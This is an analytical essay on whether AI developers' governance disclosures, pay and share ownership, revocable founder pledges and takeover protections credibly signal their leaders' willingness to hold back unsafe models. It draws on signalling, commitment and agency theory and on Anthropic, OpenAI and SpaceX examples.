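# Can governance disclosures and ownership structures credibly signal AI developers' incentives?

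## What are outsiders trying to learn, and what makes a sign believable?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors, pay staff partly in shares and earn revenue by releasing models. Their leaders also say that some models may prove too dangerous to release, and that they would hold such a model back. Because outsiders cannot see whether the leaders would do this, they look at what is visible: who owns the shares, who elects the directors, how pay moves with the share price, what the founding documents allow, and what the companies promise in their published safety policies. How much these features reveal about the leaders' incentives is a question of corporate governance, the study of who controls companies and who can hold them to account. The main tools for answering it come from economics and game theory.

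Outsiders want to know whether a company's leaders would delay or drop a profitable model if tests suggested it was unsafe. Occasionally they can observe a relevant case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead. This is some evidence that Anthropic was willing to forgo sales, but its strength is hard to judge because outsiders don't know how large those sales would have been or how much the restraint helped the company's reputation. Leaders with little interest in safety might have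 done the same if the publicity was good enough.

Governments need the answer to choose between voluntary cooperation and binding rules. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that called on AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The testing period was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. A voluntary scheme like this works well if a company's leaders would stop for a bad result anyway, but badly if they wouldn't, because the company that most needs the test has the most reason to skip it.

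Rival developers need to know whether a developer would match their restraint or take the market from them. Investors want to know how much caution will cost them, and may value a company less for the same trait that reassures a regulator. Employees can use the information to decide whether to take a job and to judge whether their superiors would act on a warning. Members of the public can use it as customers and voters, though an unsafe model would also harm many of them who had never dealt with its developer.

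### The agency problem, and whose problem it is

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of why managers need watching. In an agency relationship, a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that he will not take certain harmful actions or that the principal will be compensated if he does. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those that would be best for the principal, and Jensen and Meckling called the cost of this difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss.

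Outsiders may not know what an AI developer's leaders want (hidden aims) or what they do (hidden actions). A chief executive who would accept a year's delay for safety can give the same speech as one who would not. Outsiders also may not see whether safety tests ran for the planned time or ended early to meet a launch date. Inspection helps with hidden actions but does much less about hidden aims, since anyone can behave well while the inspectors are in the building. Jensen and Meckling assume that managers want more for themselves and analyze what they can get away with. Hidden aims matter more among AI developers than in that analysis, partly because the leaders profess unusual aims, and partly because the decision outsiders care about most may not have been made yet, which leaves no action to inspect.

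In the same paper, Jensen and Meckling objected to treating a firm as a person with motives, because its conduct results from bargaining among many people with conflicting objectives. "What OpenAI wants" is at best shorthand for what the people with final say over its decisions want, and those people can change.

Shareholders are usually treated as the principals. *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling* (Edmans, 2021) describes agency costs as the welfare losses that arise when managers don't act in shareholders' interests. The obvious remedy is to tie managers' wealth to shareholders' returns. But most outsiders who worry about unsafe AI are not shareholders, and this remedy may make things worse for them.

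Jensen and Meckling's analysis of debt shows how shareholders can gain from a project that lowers a company's total value. Suppose a company owes its lenders 50 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays 60 for certain, and the risky one has equal chances of paying 110 or nothing, for an average of 55. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the debt, so they get 10 from the safe project. From the risky one they get 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Lenders get 50 from the safe project and an average of 25 from the risky one. Choosing the risky project therefore gains shareholders 20 on average but loses lenders 25, and a manager who thinks like a shareholder chooses it. These numbers are only an illustration; Jensen and Meckling made the argument with option-pricing theory.

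Lenders can anticipate the gamble and protect themselves by paying less for the company's bonds or writing restrictions into the loan. The owner then bears the cost and has a reason to offer guarantees. Jensen and Meckling point out that such an owner would agree in advance to pay for reports checked by an independent auditor. People whom an unsafe model might harm are in roughly the same position as lenders, but they have no contract with the company and set no price, so the owner doesn't face that pressure from them. How far shareholders' interests diverge from theirs depends on how much of the harm the company would bear. A disaster that brought lawsuits or a ban would hurt shareholders too, but they can lose no more than the value of their shares, and some of the harms could be much larger than that.

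### A signal has to cost the careless more

Here, a signal is a visible choice that reveals the hidden aims of whoever makes it, because someone with different aims would lose too much by making the same choice.

Suppose developers come in two kinds, careful and careless, which look the same from outside. An observer starts 40% confident that a developer is careful. The developer can adopt a safety restriction, such as a rule that no model ships until it passes an outside test. Either kind gains 6 from being believed careful, through easier recruitment or lighter regulation (the units don't matter). The careful developer loses 2 by keeping the restriction, because its leaders would have held back most failing models anyway. The careless developer loses 10, because its leaders would have shipped those models.

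The careful developer gains 6 − 2 = 4 by adopting the restriction, so it does. The careless developer would end up with 6 − 10 = −4, so it does not. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an observer who sees the restriction should then believe

P(careful | adopts) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 1.

Confidence rises from 40% to 100%. An observer who sees no restriction should conclude, just as firmly, that the developer is careless.

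If the restriction instead costs the careless developer 5, still well above the careful developer's 2, the careless developer gains 6 − 5 = 1 by adopting it and does so too. The formula becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), which is 40%, so the observer has learned nothing. For the restriction to distinguish the two developers, the value of being believed has to fall between their costs. It therefore also fails if the costs stay at 2 and 10 but the value of being believed grows to 12, because the careless developer then gains 2 by imitating the careful one. So a restriction that distinguished careful developers from careless ones when they were small laboratories may stop doing so once enormous sums depend on looking responsible.

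Intermediate cases are probably more common than either extreme. If one careless developer in five finds an easy way to comply, the observer's confidence after seeing the restriction is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), or about 77%. The example also fixes the reward at 6 regardless of what observers believe. In a fuller model, wary observers would reward adoption less, some imitators would give up, and confidence could settle between the extremes. The figure of 10 assumes the careless developer has to keep the restriction. If its leaders can drop the rule as soon as it constrains them, the true figure is far lower.

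The logic comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which employers cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip it if 1 > 2 − y\*, or y\* > 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, or y\* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education does not raise productivity. Spence called it a critical assumption that signalling costs are lower for more productive workers, because otherwise everyone would invest in the signal in the same way.

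Spence also noted that a characteristic may work as a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. Similarly, a voting structure might clearly show that the founders want freedom from investors without showing what they want it for.

The comparison with the job market is weakest on how observers learn. Spence's employers hire people, find out how productive they are, and correct their beliefs over many rounds. Outsiders who watch AI developers have only a handful of companies to observe and few occasions on which safety clearly cost a great deal of money. Nobody has measured the 2 and the 10, so an observer has to estimate them by asking what a careless leadership would lose under a given rule, and two reasonable observers may disagree. On the other hand, a reputation for honesty is worth something to the large AI developers, who face the same audiences repeatedly, but not to Spence's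 applicants, who are numerous and rarely in the market.

### Commitment changes what pays

A commitment is a step that changes its maker's own later options or payoffs so that keeping a promise becomes the better choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the essence of such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He now has reason to refuse, so the seller doesn't have to judge his character to believe him.

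A commitment can also constrain the careless developer. Its leaders save 10 by dropping the safety restriction, so they will keep it, grudgingly, if a contract makes them forfeit 12 for dropping it. If a regulator imposes that contract on every developer, the observer is still only 40% confident that any one of them is careful, but can be nearly certain that the restriction will hold. If a developer signs the contract freely, for the reward of 6, the signature is also a signal, because careless leaders would not give up 10 to gain 6. It is easy to confuse constraining leaders with revealing their aims. An outsider who only wants one specific rule to hold doesn't need to know the leaders' aims, but those aims matter a good deal in situations that no rule covers.

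Schelling spent much of the essay on how commitments fail. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. It is therefore worth finding out who could release a company from a governance promise and what they would accept in return. Commitments also fail when the limits that trigger a penalty are vague, because both sides will find a reason to decide that nobody crossed them. Schelling cited the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In 1950 it announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest, but it had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer's promise to apply "stronger" safeguards has the same defect if it states no baseline.

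The law offers one way to make a promise believable. Schelling observed that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay. Outsiders can therefore ask who, if anyone, could sue an AI developer for breaking a safety promise.

Work on AI policy often files all of this under "costly signals". CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did so in a 2023 brief, which defines such signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down. By the definitions used here that is closer to commitment. The brief lists four mechanisms:

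- tying hands, through public pledges such as a promise to test models
- sunk costs, priced in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and can recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret

Money already spent on a testing laboratory may help show that a developer's leaders care about testing, but it does not stop them from ignoring a test result.

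### What plain words can carry

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make and break without expense or penalty, but it can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) stress is costless. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In the best available equilibrium, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are.

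Suppose, for example, that a model's risk lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with each value equally likely. A regulator wants safeguards that match the risk. The developer knows the risk and wants safeguards 0.1 lighter than that, and both sides dislike safeguards that are too heavy as much as ones that are too light by the same amount. If the regulator took exact reports at face value, the developer would always understate the risk. But a coarse message can still be credible, with "low" meaning a risk below 0.7 and "high" a risk above it. The regulator responds to "low" with safeguards of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 would like safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so no developer gains by switching messages. If the developer wanted safeguards lighter by 0.25 or more, no dividing line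 would work, and its messages would convey no information about the risk.

In this example, the alarming message is more precise than "low", which covers everything up to 0.7, because a developer that wants light treatment has no reason to send a false alarm. This gives outsiders some reason to take a developer's admission of danger more seriously than its reassurance. This is only a presumption, because a company may also profit from a reputation for building very powerful systems, which would tempt it to exaggerate the danger.

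### Early applications to AI developers

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied these ideas directly to AI companies. Beneficence signalling covers all the ways developers can convey that their technology and their way of building it are good for society. Rosenstock counts as a "signal" any visible output from which others draw conclusions, including things a company never meant to communicate. Even under this broad definition, a statement of ethical principles signals ethical intent only if the companies that issue such statements reliably behave ethically. A statement can therefore be useless for predicting what a company will do, even if the people who wrote it were entirely sincere.

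Rosenstock argues that a sign is informative when it is hard to fake, and that one way to make it hard to fake is for it to take a lot of resources to produce. A gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard to imitate because it takes agility. Bright colours warn that a frog is poisonous, but harmless frogs copy them. An ethics page is more like the frog's colours, and an outside audit with real access is probably closer to the gazelle's leap, though that depends on what the auditors get to see. Rosenstock adds that signs become less informative once regulators or customers reward them, because companies then work on the indicator, which stops matching the conduct it used to accompany.

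The paper also bears on why rivals watch each other. It discusses an argument by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield that if responsible development costs anything extra, even well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. Believable signs of cooperative intent can help developers avoid this outcome. An earlier model by Rosenstock and O'Connor supports the idea, but only if players meet repeatedly and some are willing to risk trusting first.

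Rosenstock is sceptical of relying entirely on credible commitments, because everyone wants the benefit of having promised without having to follow through, and compliance with promises about complex technical work is hard to judge. Rosenstock suggests looking for broader marks of trustworthiness, including by-products of a company's ordinary business. The warning is fair, but the alternative is hardly easier. Rosenstock accepts that nobody can observe intentions directly, and an observer who reads ordinary conduct for evidence still faces Spence's question of what the same conduct would have cost a careless company. The paper offers a framework but no data on actual developers, so it cannot settle which signs work.

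### The corporate features that outsiders read

Most of the possible signs and commitments involve a few legal structures. The board of directors oversees the company on the owners' behalf, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the board, but a company can let someone else fill some of the seats.

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding legal document, and changing it normally takes a shareholder vote. The bylaws rank below the charter and set internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections. In many companies, the board can amend them alone. A safety policy on a website usually ranks below both, and management may be able to rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

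A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. But the directors have wide discretion in how they strike that balance, which is what Schelling warned about.

Supervoting shares give their holders a far larger portion of the votes than of the company's value. If founders own 10% of a company's shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the founders cast 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%. They can then outvote investors who want a risky model released early or held back.

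## What do pay and shareholdings reveal about a developer's leaders?

Votes settle who decides whether to release a model. Pay and shareholdings affect what those people stand to gain or lose by the decision. Economists summarise this with pay-performance sensitivity, which is how much a manager's wealth changes when the company's value changes by a given amount:

pay-performance sensitivity = change in the manager's wealth / change in the company's value

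If a manager's only financial tie to the company is a 2% shareholding, the sensitivity is 2%, so the manager gains or loses $20 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain or lose. *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) gives the best-known estimate of this sensitivity, based on the records of more than 2,000 chief executives of large US companies between 1974 and 1986. The average executive's wealth rose or fell by $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost. About $2.50 of this came from shares the executive already owned, and the rest from changes in pay, options and the risk of dismissal. Jensen and Murphy thought this was surprisingly little. At that rate, an executive who wastes $10 million of the company's money on a jet loses only $32,500.

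The usual objection is that a tiny fraction of a very large company is still a lot of money. Hall and Liebman (1998) made a similar argument in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, and found that executives made very different amounts in good and bad years because of their shares and options. Suppose two executives each gain or lose $3.25 for every $1,000 change in their company's value, and one company is worth $10 billion while the other is worth $1 trillion. A 10% fall in value would cost the first executive $3.25 million and the second $325 million.

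The better measure depends on the decision. The jet costs the same whatever the size of the company, so the $3.25 figure is the right measure for that purchase. Delaying a flagship model probably changes the whole company's value by some percentage, so a more useful measure for that decision is how much money the person deciding would lose if the company's value fell by 10%.

### Options, and losses that fall on others

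Executives often hold options as well as shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price agreed now. Its holder profits if the share price rises above the agreed price, and doesn't use the option if it ends up below.

Suppose a share trades at 100 and an executive has an option to buy it at 100. A careful launch of a new model would certainly raise the price to 105. A hasty launch has equal chances of moving it to 140 or 50, an average of 95, so shareholders do better on average with the careful launch. But the option is worth 5 after the careful launch and either 40 or nothing after the hasty one, an average of 20, so the executive prefers the hasty launch.

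Plain shares have a milder version of the same defect, because limited liability caps shareholders' losses. Suppose a company worth 100 is considering releasing a model, with a 90% chance of adding 20 to the company's value and a 10% chance of an accident that does 300 of damage. Shareholders gain 18 on average from the added value and lose 10 on average from accidents, since an accident can only wipe out the 100 they have. That leaves them 8 ahead. When everybody is counted, the average loss from accidents is 30 and the gain is still 18, so the release does net harm of 12. A leader who holds only plain shares and cares only about money would release the model.

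There is decent evidence that stock options lead executives to take more risk. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) studied companies that set option grants on multi-year schedules, which give some executives larger grants for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects that year. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised share price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, though, and it isn't obvious that an executive who borrows more would also skimp on safety tests.

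The effect also fades once the share price is far above the agreed price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received options in 2025 to buy shares at $2.38 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. At that price each option is worth about $80.60, and a 10% fall in the share price would cut its value by about 10%, much like a share's. So an outsider who knows only that an executive has options knows very little about that executive's appetite for risk.

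### When a stake works as a signal

A leader's stake can affect their incentives, meaning what they would want to do. Shareholdings might also be signals in Spence's sense, because leaders choose how much to keep.

*Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) studies an entrepreneur who knows how good a project is and wants to sell part of it to investors who don't. Keeping a large stake is risky for him because it leaves his wealth in one place. Suppose a good company is worth 100 on average and a poor one 60, and the founder of either would pay 25 to avoid the risk of keeping half. If investors take a half-share kept by the founder as a sign of quality, they will pay 50 for the other half. The founder of the good company then has 50 in cash and 50 in shares, less 25 for the risk, or 75. He would get only 60 by selling everything,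 because investors would assume the company is poor. If the founder of the poor company also kept half, he would have 50 in cash and 30 in shares, less the same 25, or 55, so he does better by selling everything for 60. Both founders bear the same risk, so the stake works as a signal only because the kept shares are worth less to the founder of the poor company.

*The Determination of Financial Structure* (Ross, 1977) showed that a manager's pay contract can make his other choices informative. Suppose a good company will be worth 100 next year and a poor one 50, and that the manager receives 1% of the company's market value today but forfeits 1 if it later fails to repay its debts. The good company's manager can safely let it owe 80. If the poor company's manager did the same, he would earn an extra 0.5 by raising today's market value from 50 to 100, but would forfeit 1 when the company defaulted.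 So investors who know the contract can infer the company's quality from its debt.

Both results depend on investors seeing the arrangement and on the manager being unable to undo it in private. A founder who keeps half the company but buys a contract that pays him when the share price falls no longer bears the risk, and the founder of a poor company could do the same. In Ross's example, a manager whose friends promised to reimburse the penalty of 1 would have no reason to fear default. US law helps somewhat by normally requiring the leaders of a listed company to report trades in its shares within two business days, but leaders of private companies face no such rule.

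In Leland and Pyle's model, a founder who keeps shares in his company reveals that he believes it will be profitable. Outsiders want to know whether an AI developer's leaders are cautious, and the same stake may be useless or even misleading as evidence of that. Suppose the company will be worth 100 under leaders who ship everything and 90 under leaders who hold some models back. Half the shares are then worth 50 to a careless founder and 45 to a careful one, so the careless founder has slightly more reason to keep them. The careful founder has more reason to keep them if carelessness would probably lead to a disaster that ruins the company.

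A founder's decision to give up shares is also hard to interpret. If he really gives up a fortune, he shows that he cares less about money than outsiders may have supposed, which rules out one motive for cutting corners. But a founder who would cut corners to beat a rival might give up the fortune just as readily.

### What the Anthropic founders' pledge changes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus, the disclosure document US companies file before selling shares to the public, gives enough detail to estimate the value of its founders' shares. According to Financial Express, each of the seven co-founders had between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares on 30 September. These counts include some options and promised shares and, for Amodei, shares subject to voting proxies. At the $83 offer price, 242 million shares are worth $20.1 billion.

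Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal shares in the company to charitable causes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That would leave each of them with about $4.0 billion. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder would have lost $2.0 billion before the pledge. After it, the loss would be $0.4 billion, counting only the shares the founder means to keep.

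By Jensen and Murphy's measure, a founder's wealth changes by $13 to $18 for every $1,000 change in Anthropic's value, or by about $2.70 to $3.70 if only his unpledged shares are counted. The ranges reflect two values The Tech Portal gives for the company at the offer price, about $1.1 trillion on shares already issued and about $1.5 trillion with options and other promised shares included. The second range includes the $3.25 that Jensen and Murphy considered weak. Their measure is a poor guide in this case, because a 10% change in Anthropic's value would change the value of the unpledged shares by about $0.4 billion, more than twenty times the roughly $18 million Amodei received in total pay for 2025.

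A founder might not notice the loss. Each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and received about $280 million before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. Someone with that much cash can lose $0.4 billion on paper without changing how they live. The share price also moves a good deal without any safety delay. It fell from $97.17 at the close on the first day to $82.79 at the close on 25 November, which cut the value of each founder's holding by about $3.5 billion in under a week.

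The inference from the pledge has two larger weaknesses. The first is that the founders can back out. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing described the pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. A founder who intended to give nothing away could have signed as easily as one who meant it, so signing is weak evidence that a founder will give. Backing out would bring embarrassment and perhaps trouble with staff who joined partly because of such promises. This reversal cost, meaning everything someone loses by undoing a promise or a governance feature, is real, but it may look small next to $16 billion. Large transfers to charities that the founders don't control would be much better evidence, because the founders couldn't get the money back.

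The other weakness is that a founder who cares about the charities still wants the share price to be high. Let w be how much he values a dollar given away compared with a dollar kept. A 10% fall in the price then costs him the equivalent of

$2.0 billion × (0.2 + 0.8w).

If w is 0, the answer is the $0.4 billion above. If w is one half, it is $1.2 billion, and if w is 1, the pledge changes nothing. A value above 1 is also possible, since a person can use only so much money for himself, while a charity that works on disease can use billions. The pledge therefore does most to weaken the share price's influence on a founder who plans to keep his word but doesn't much care what the money does, which seems an unlikely combination. A founder with real concern for strangers should also count the people an unsafe model might hurt, and this may well outweigh the charities' loss. In that case the restraint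 comes from his concern, and the revocable pledge is only weak evidence that he has it.

Anthropic's corporate giving also ties money for good causes to the company's growth. In October 2026 it proposed a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline Anthropic had yet to disclose. If the value rose 50% above the baseline and the board granted the extra shares, the fund's holding would grow from 5% to 10.5% of the baseline value (7% of 150%). Because the money for good causes would more than double, anyone inside Anthropic who cares about those causes would have a strong reason to want growth. The company would also wholly own the fund. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center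 for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the plan but said he would wait for evidence of what happens, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

The founders sold only about 1.4% of their holdings. Leland and Pyle would read this as a sign of confidence in the company, but the founders may have had other reasons to keep their shares. A lock-up agreement bars them from selling more for up to 365 days, The Tech Portal reports. The co-founders also hold a majority of the ordinary votes through a jointly run company, Founder LLC, which can remove a member who sells too many shares. A founder who privately thought the shares overpriced might keep them to stay in control.

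### Altman, Musk and the limits of a pay table

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is at the opposite extreme. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which he confirmed that he holds no direct shares in the company and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. His pay-performance sensitivity is therefore close to zero, at least on paper. He also said that OpenAI would put its mission first after a listing, and that if the share price fell as a result, "then it falls." This is more believable from him than from someone with $20 billion at stake, because the fall would cost him little, but the statement isn't binding and he could make it without meaning it.

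Altman also said it was a mistake not to have taken shares, and called the lack of them a "trust-destroying thing." His experience suggests that giving up money does not necessarily make a leader look trustworthy. Outsiders know roughly what a chief executive with shares wants, but when he has none they wonder what else he is getting, and some find an answer in his other investments. CNA's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* reports that a document shown in court in May 2026 put his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a fusion developer that signed an agreement in 2024 to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman testified that he had recused himself from that deal on both sides. Recusal would keep him out of the negotiation, but Helion is still probably worth more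 if OpenAI grows quickly and needs a lot of power.

Altman's lack of shares may also be temporary. Celebrity Net Worth, an outlet that deserves some caution, reports in *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* that a leaked table of OpenAI's owners has "TBD" beside his name. If Altman expects a grant later, he already has a reason to care about the share price. The same article reports that Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, acknowledged at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, so a 10% fall would cost him about $3 billion. Altman's position is therefore a poor guide to the incentives of OpenAI's leadership as a whole.

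Much of this information came out through interviews, leaks and a lawsuit. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, OpenAI filed a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator in May 2026, but the draft is confidential and no listing is due before 2027. Ross's argument depends on outsiders having a pay contract they can read, and they don't have one for OpenAI.

Elon Musk's case shows that annual pay can reveal little about a leader's incentives. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, paid him $54,080 as chief executive in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. But SpaceX has promised him restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts one million people on Mars. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June 2026, so its value would have to more than quadruple. The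 award resembles an option with a very high agreed price. Musk gets nothing from it if SpaceX narrowly misses the targets, which makes a long shot more attractive than steady progress, although he is already so wealthy that the award may hardly affect his choices.

An executive's reported pay for a single year depends on how it is measured. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual measure, including $8.8 million for personal security. By another measure that US companies must publish, which includes changes in the value of shares he has yet to receive, he made $213.9 million. The second figure is more useful for judging his incentives, and a list of everything he owns would be better still.

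### Pay tied to safety

If owning shares gives leaders an incentive to favour early release, a board could try to offset it by making part of their pay depend on safety. Many companies already tie pay to environmental and social goals, with mixed results.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined the pay disclosures of the very large US companies in the S&P 100. Just over half tied some of the chief executive's pay to environmental, social or governance goals. These goals usually covered only a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, so an executive who pursued them might neglect whatever the company didn't measure. In almost every case, outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding or just a way to pay the executive more.

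*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein, 2023) reported more encouraging results. The share of companies in its international sample that tied executive pay to ESG goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these goals tended to improve on environmental and social outcomes, but not on financial ones. This is a correlation, and companies may adopt the goals when they already intend to improve. The two papers are compatible, because pay goals could work at some companies even if outsiders can't assess them at most companies.

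Such goals seem hard to apply to AI safety. Companies can count tonnes of carbon, but the outcome that matters most for an AI developer is a rare disaster, which may never happen whether its leaders are careful or careless. A board that rewarded leaders for having no reported incidents might mostly discourage reporting rather than prevent incidents.

None of the pay terms reported for Anthropic or SpaceX depends on AI safety. Anthropic's 2026 equity awards for its top executives depend on continued service and on the listing going ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, and the company said its equity pay was meant to retain leaders and align them with long-term shareholder value. That purpose fits oddly with Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. There may still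 be safety-linked terms that the press has not reported, or a board may consider safety informally when it sets pay. The nearest example among big developers is probably Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that cybersecurity would decide one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. This followed serious breaches of Microsoft's systems and concerned ordinary computer security.

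A safety bonus would be far too small to matter much at Anthropic. If all of Amodei's $18 million in pay for 2025 had depended on safety, a rise of less than 0.1% in the share price would have offset the loss, or about 0.45% if he counted only his unpledged shares. A serious scheme would have to put the shares themselves at risk, for example by making founders forfeit a large part of their holdings if a released model caused grave harm. By Ross's reasoning, leaders who were known to face that penalty and released a model anyway would be showing that they thought it was safe.

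### Ambition, rivalry and belief in the mission

Even a complete list of a leader's assets would leave out non-financial motives. When the interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", adding that he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful job in the world and leave a mark. An executive with those aims may dislike a long delay as much as any shareholder, because a company that falls behind has less impact.

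Rivalry can also make a leader's shareholding hard to interpret. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes a chief executive who had spent the year feuding with other AI leaders and members of the government. Some people in the industry saw him as a safety-minded leader who had left OpenAI over his principles, while others thought he wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. His shareholding is equally consistent with both views.

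Belief in the mission is even harder to interpret, because it can favour either speed or restraint. According to the profile, Amodei hoped that Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the direction of the industry. Someone who thinks the world is safer with his company at the front has a reason to keep up with rivals, and would still have it if he gave away all his shares. The same belief could make him stop when a model seems too dangerous, and outsiders may not find out which he will do until he faces that choice.

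Amodei has cited his staff's behaviour as evidence that the mission matters. When Meta was making enormous pay offers to AI researchers in 2025, he said that fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies and that Meta was trying to buy something that could not be bought (Entrepreneur, *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta*). Turning down that much money probably reveals something about the people who did it. But Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, and sixteen months later it listed at more than six times that. Employees who expected even part of this rise had a good financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the mission.

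## What do protection from takeovers and investor pressure reveal?

Leaders who want to hold back a profitable model need to keep their jobs. Investors who dislike the decision can vote out the directors, or sell their shares to a buyer who will replace them. Many companies therefore have takeover defences, rules that make it harder for a buyer to gain control against the board's wishes, and some founders hold enough votes to outvote other investors. How much this protection should reassure outsiders depends on what the leaders would have done under pressure.

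### How the threat of takeover disciplines managers

Manne's *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965) makes the classic argument for leaving managers exposed to takeovers. Suppose a company would be worth 100 under capable managers, but its present managers run it so badly that its shares are worth only 70 in total. A buyer can offer 85, replace the managers and gain 15, and the old shareholders gain 15 too. The threat of such a takeover gives managers a reason to run the company better, even if no buyer ever appears. Small shareholders would struggle to put the same pressure on managers themselves. As the free-market think tank FEE points out, the average one owns too little of a company for watching its managers to be worthwhile.

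Manne's fundamental premise was that a company's share price closely follows the quality of its management. An AI developer's leaders may deliberately break that link. Suppose they hold back a model that would have added 30 to the company's value because they fear an accident that would mostly hurt other people. The shares may fall from 100 to 70, just as they would under incompetent managers. A buyer could then make the same 15 by releasing the model.

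Takeovers may discipline managers less than Manne hoped. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the empirical literature, concludes that the market for control produces "no meaningful benefits at all". Size also protects the largest AI developers, since few buyers could raise $1.1 trillion for Anthropic, let alone a premium. Their leaders probably have more reason to worry about shareholders voting against directors and investors refusing to supply more money than about takeovers.

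### Why the same threat can make managers short-sighted

Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, examined the complaint that takeover pressure makes managers sacrifice long-term interests to raise current profits. He argued that shareholders know less than managers do, so they may undervalue the company when earnings are temporarily low, which makes a takeover at a low price more likely. Managers who fear this try to keep current earnings up, even if it means giving up a worthwhile investment.

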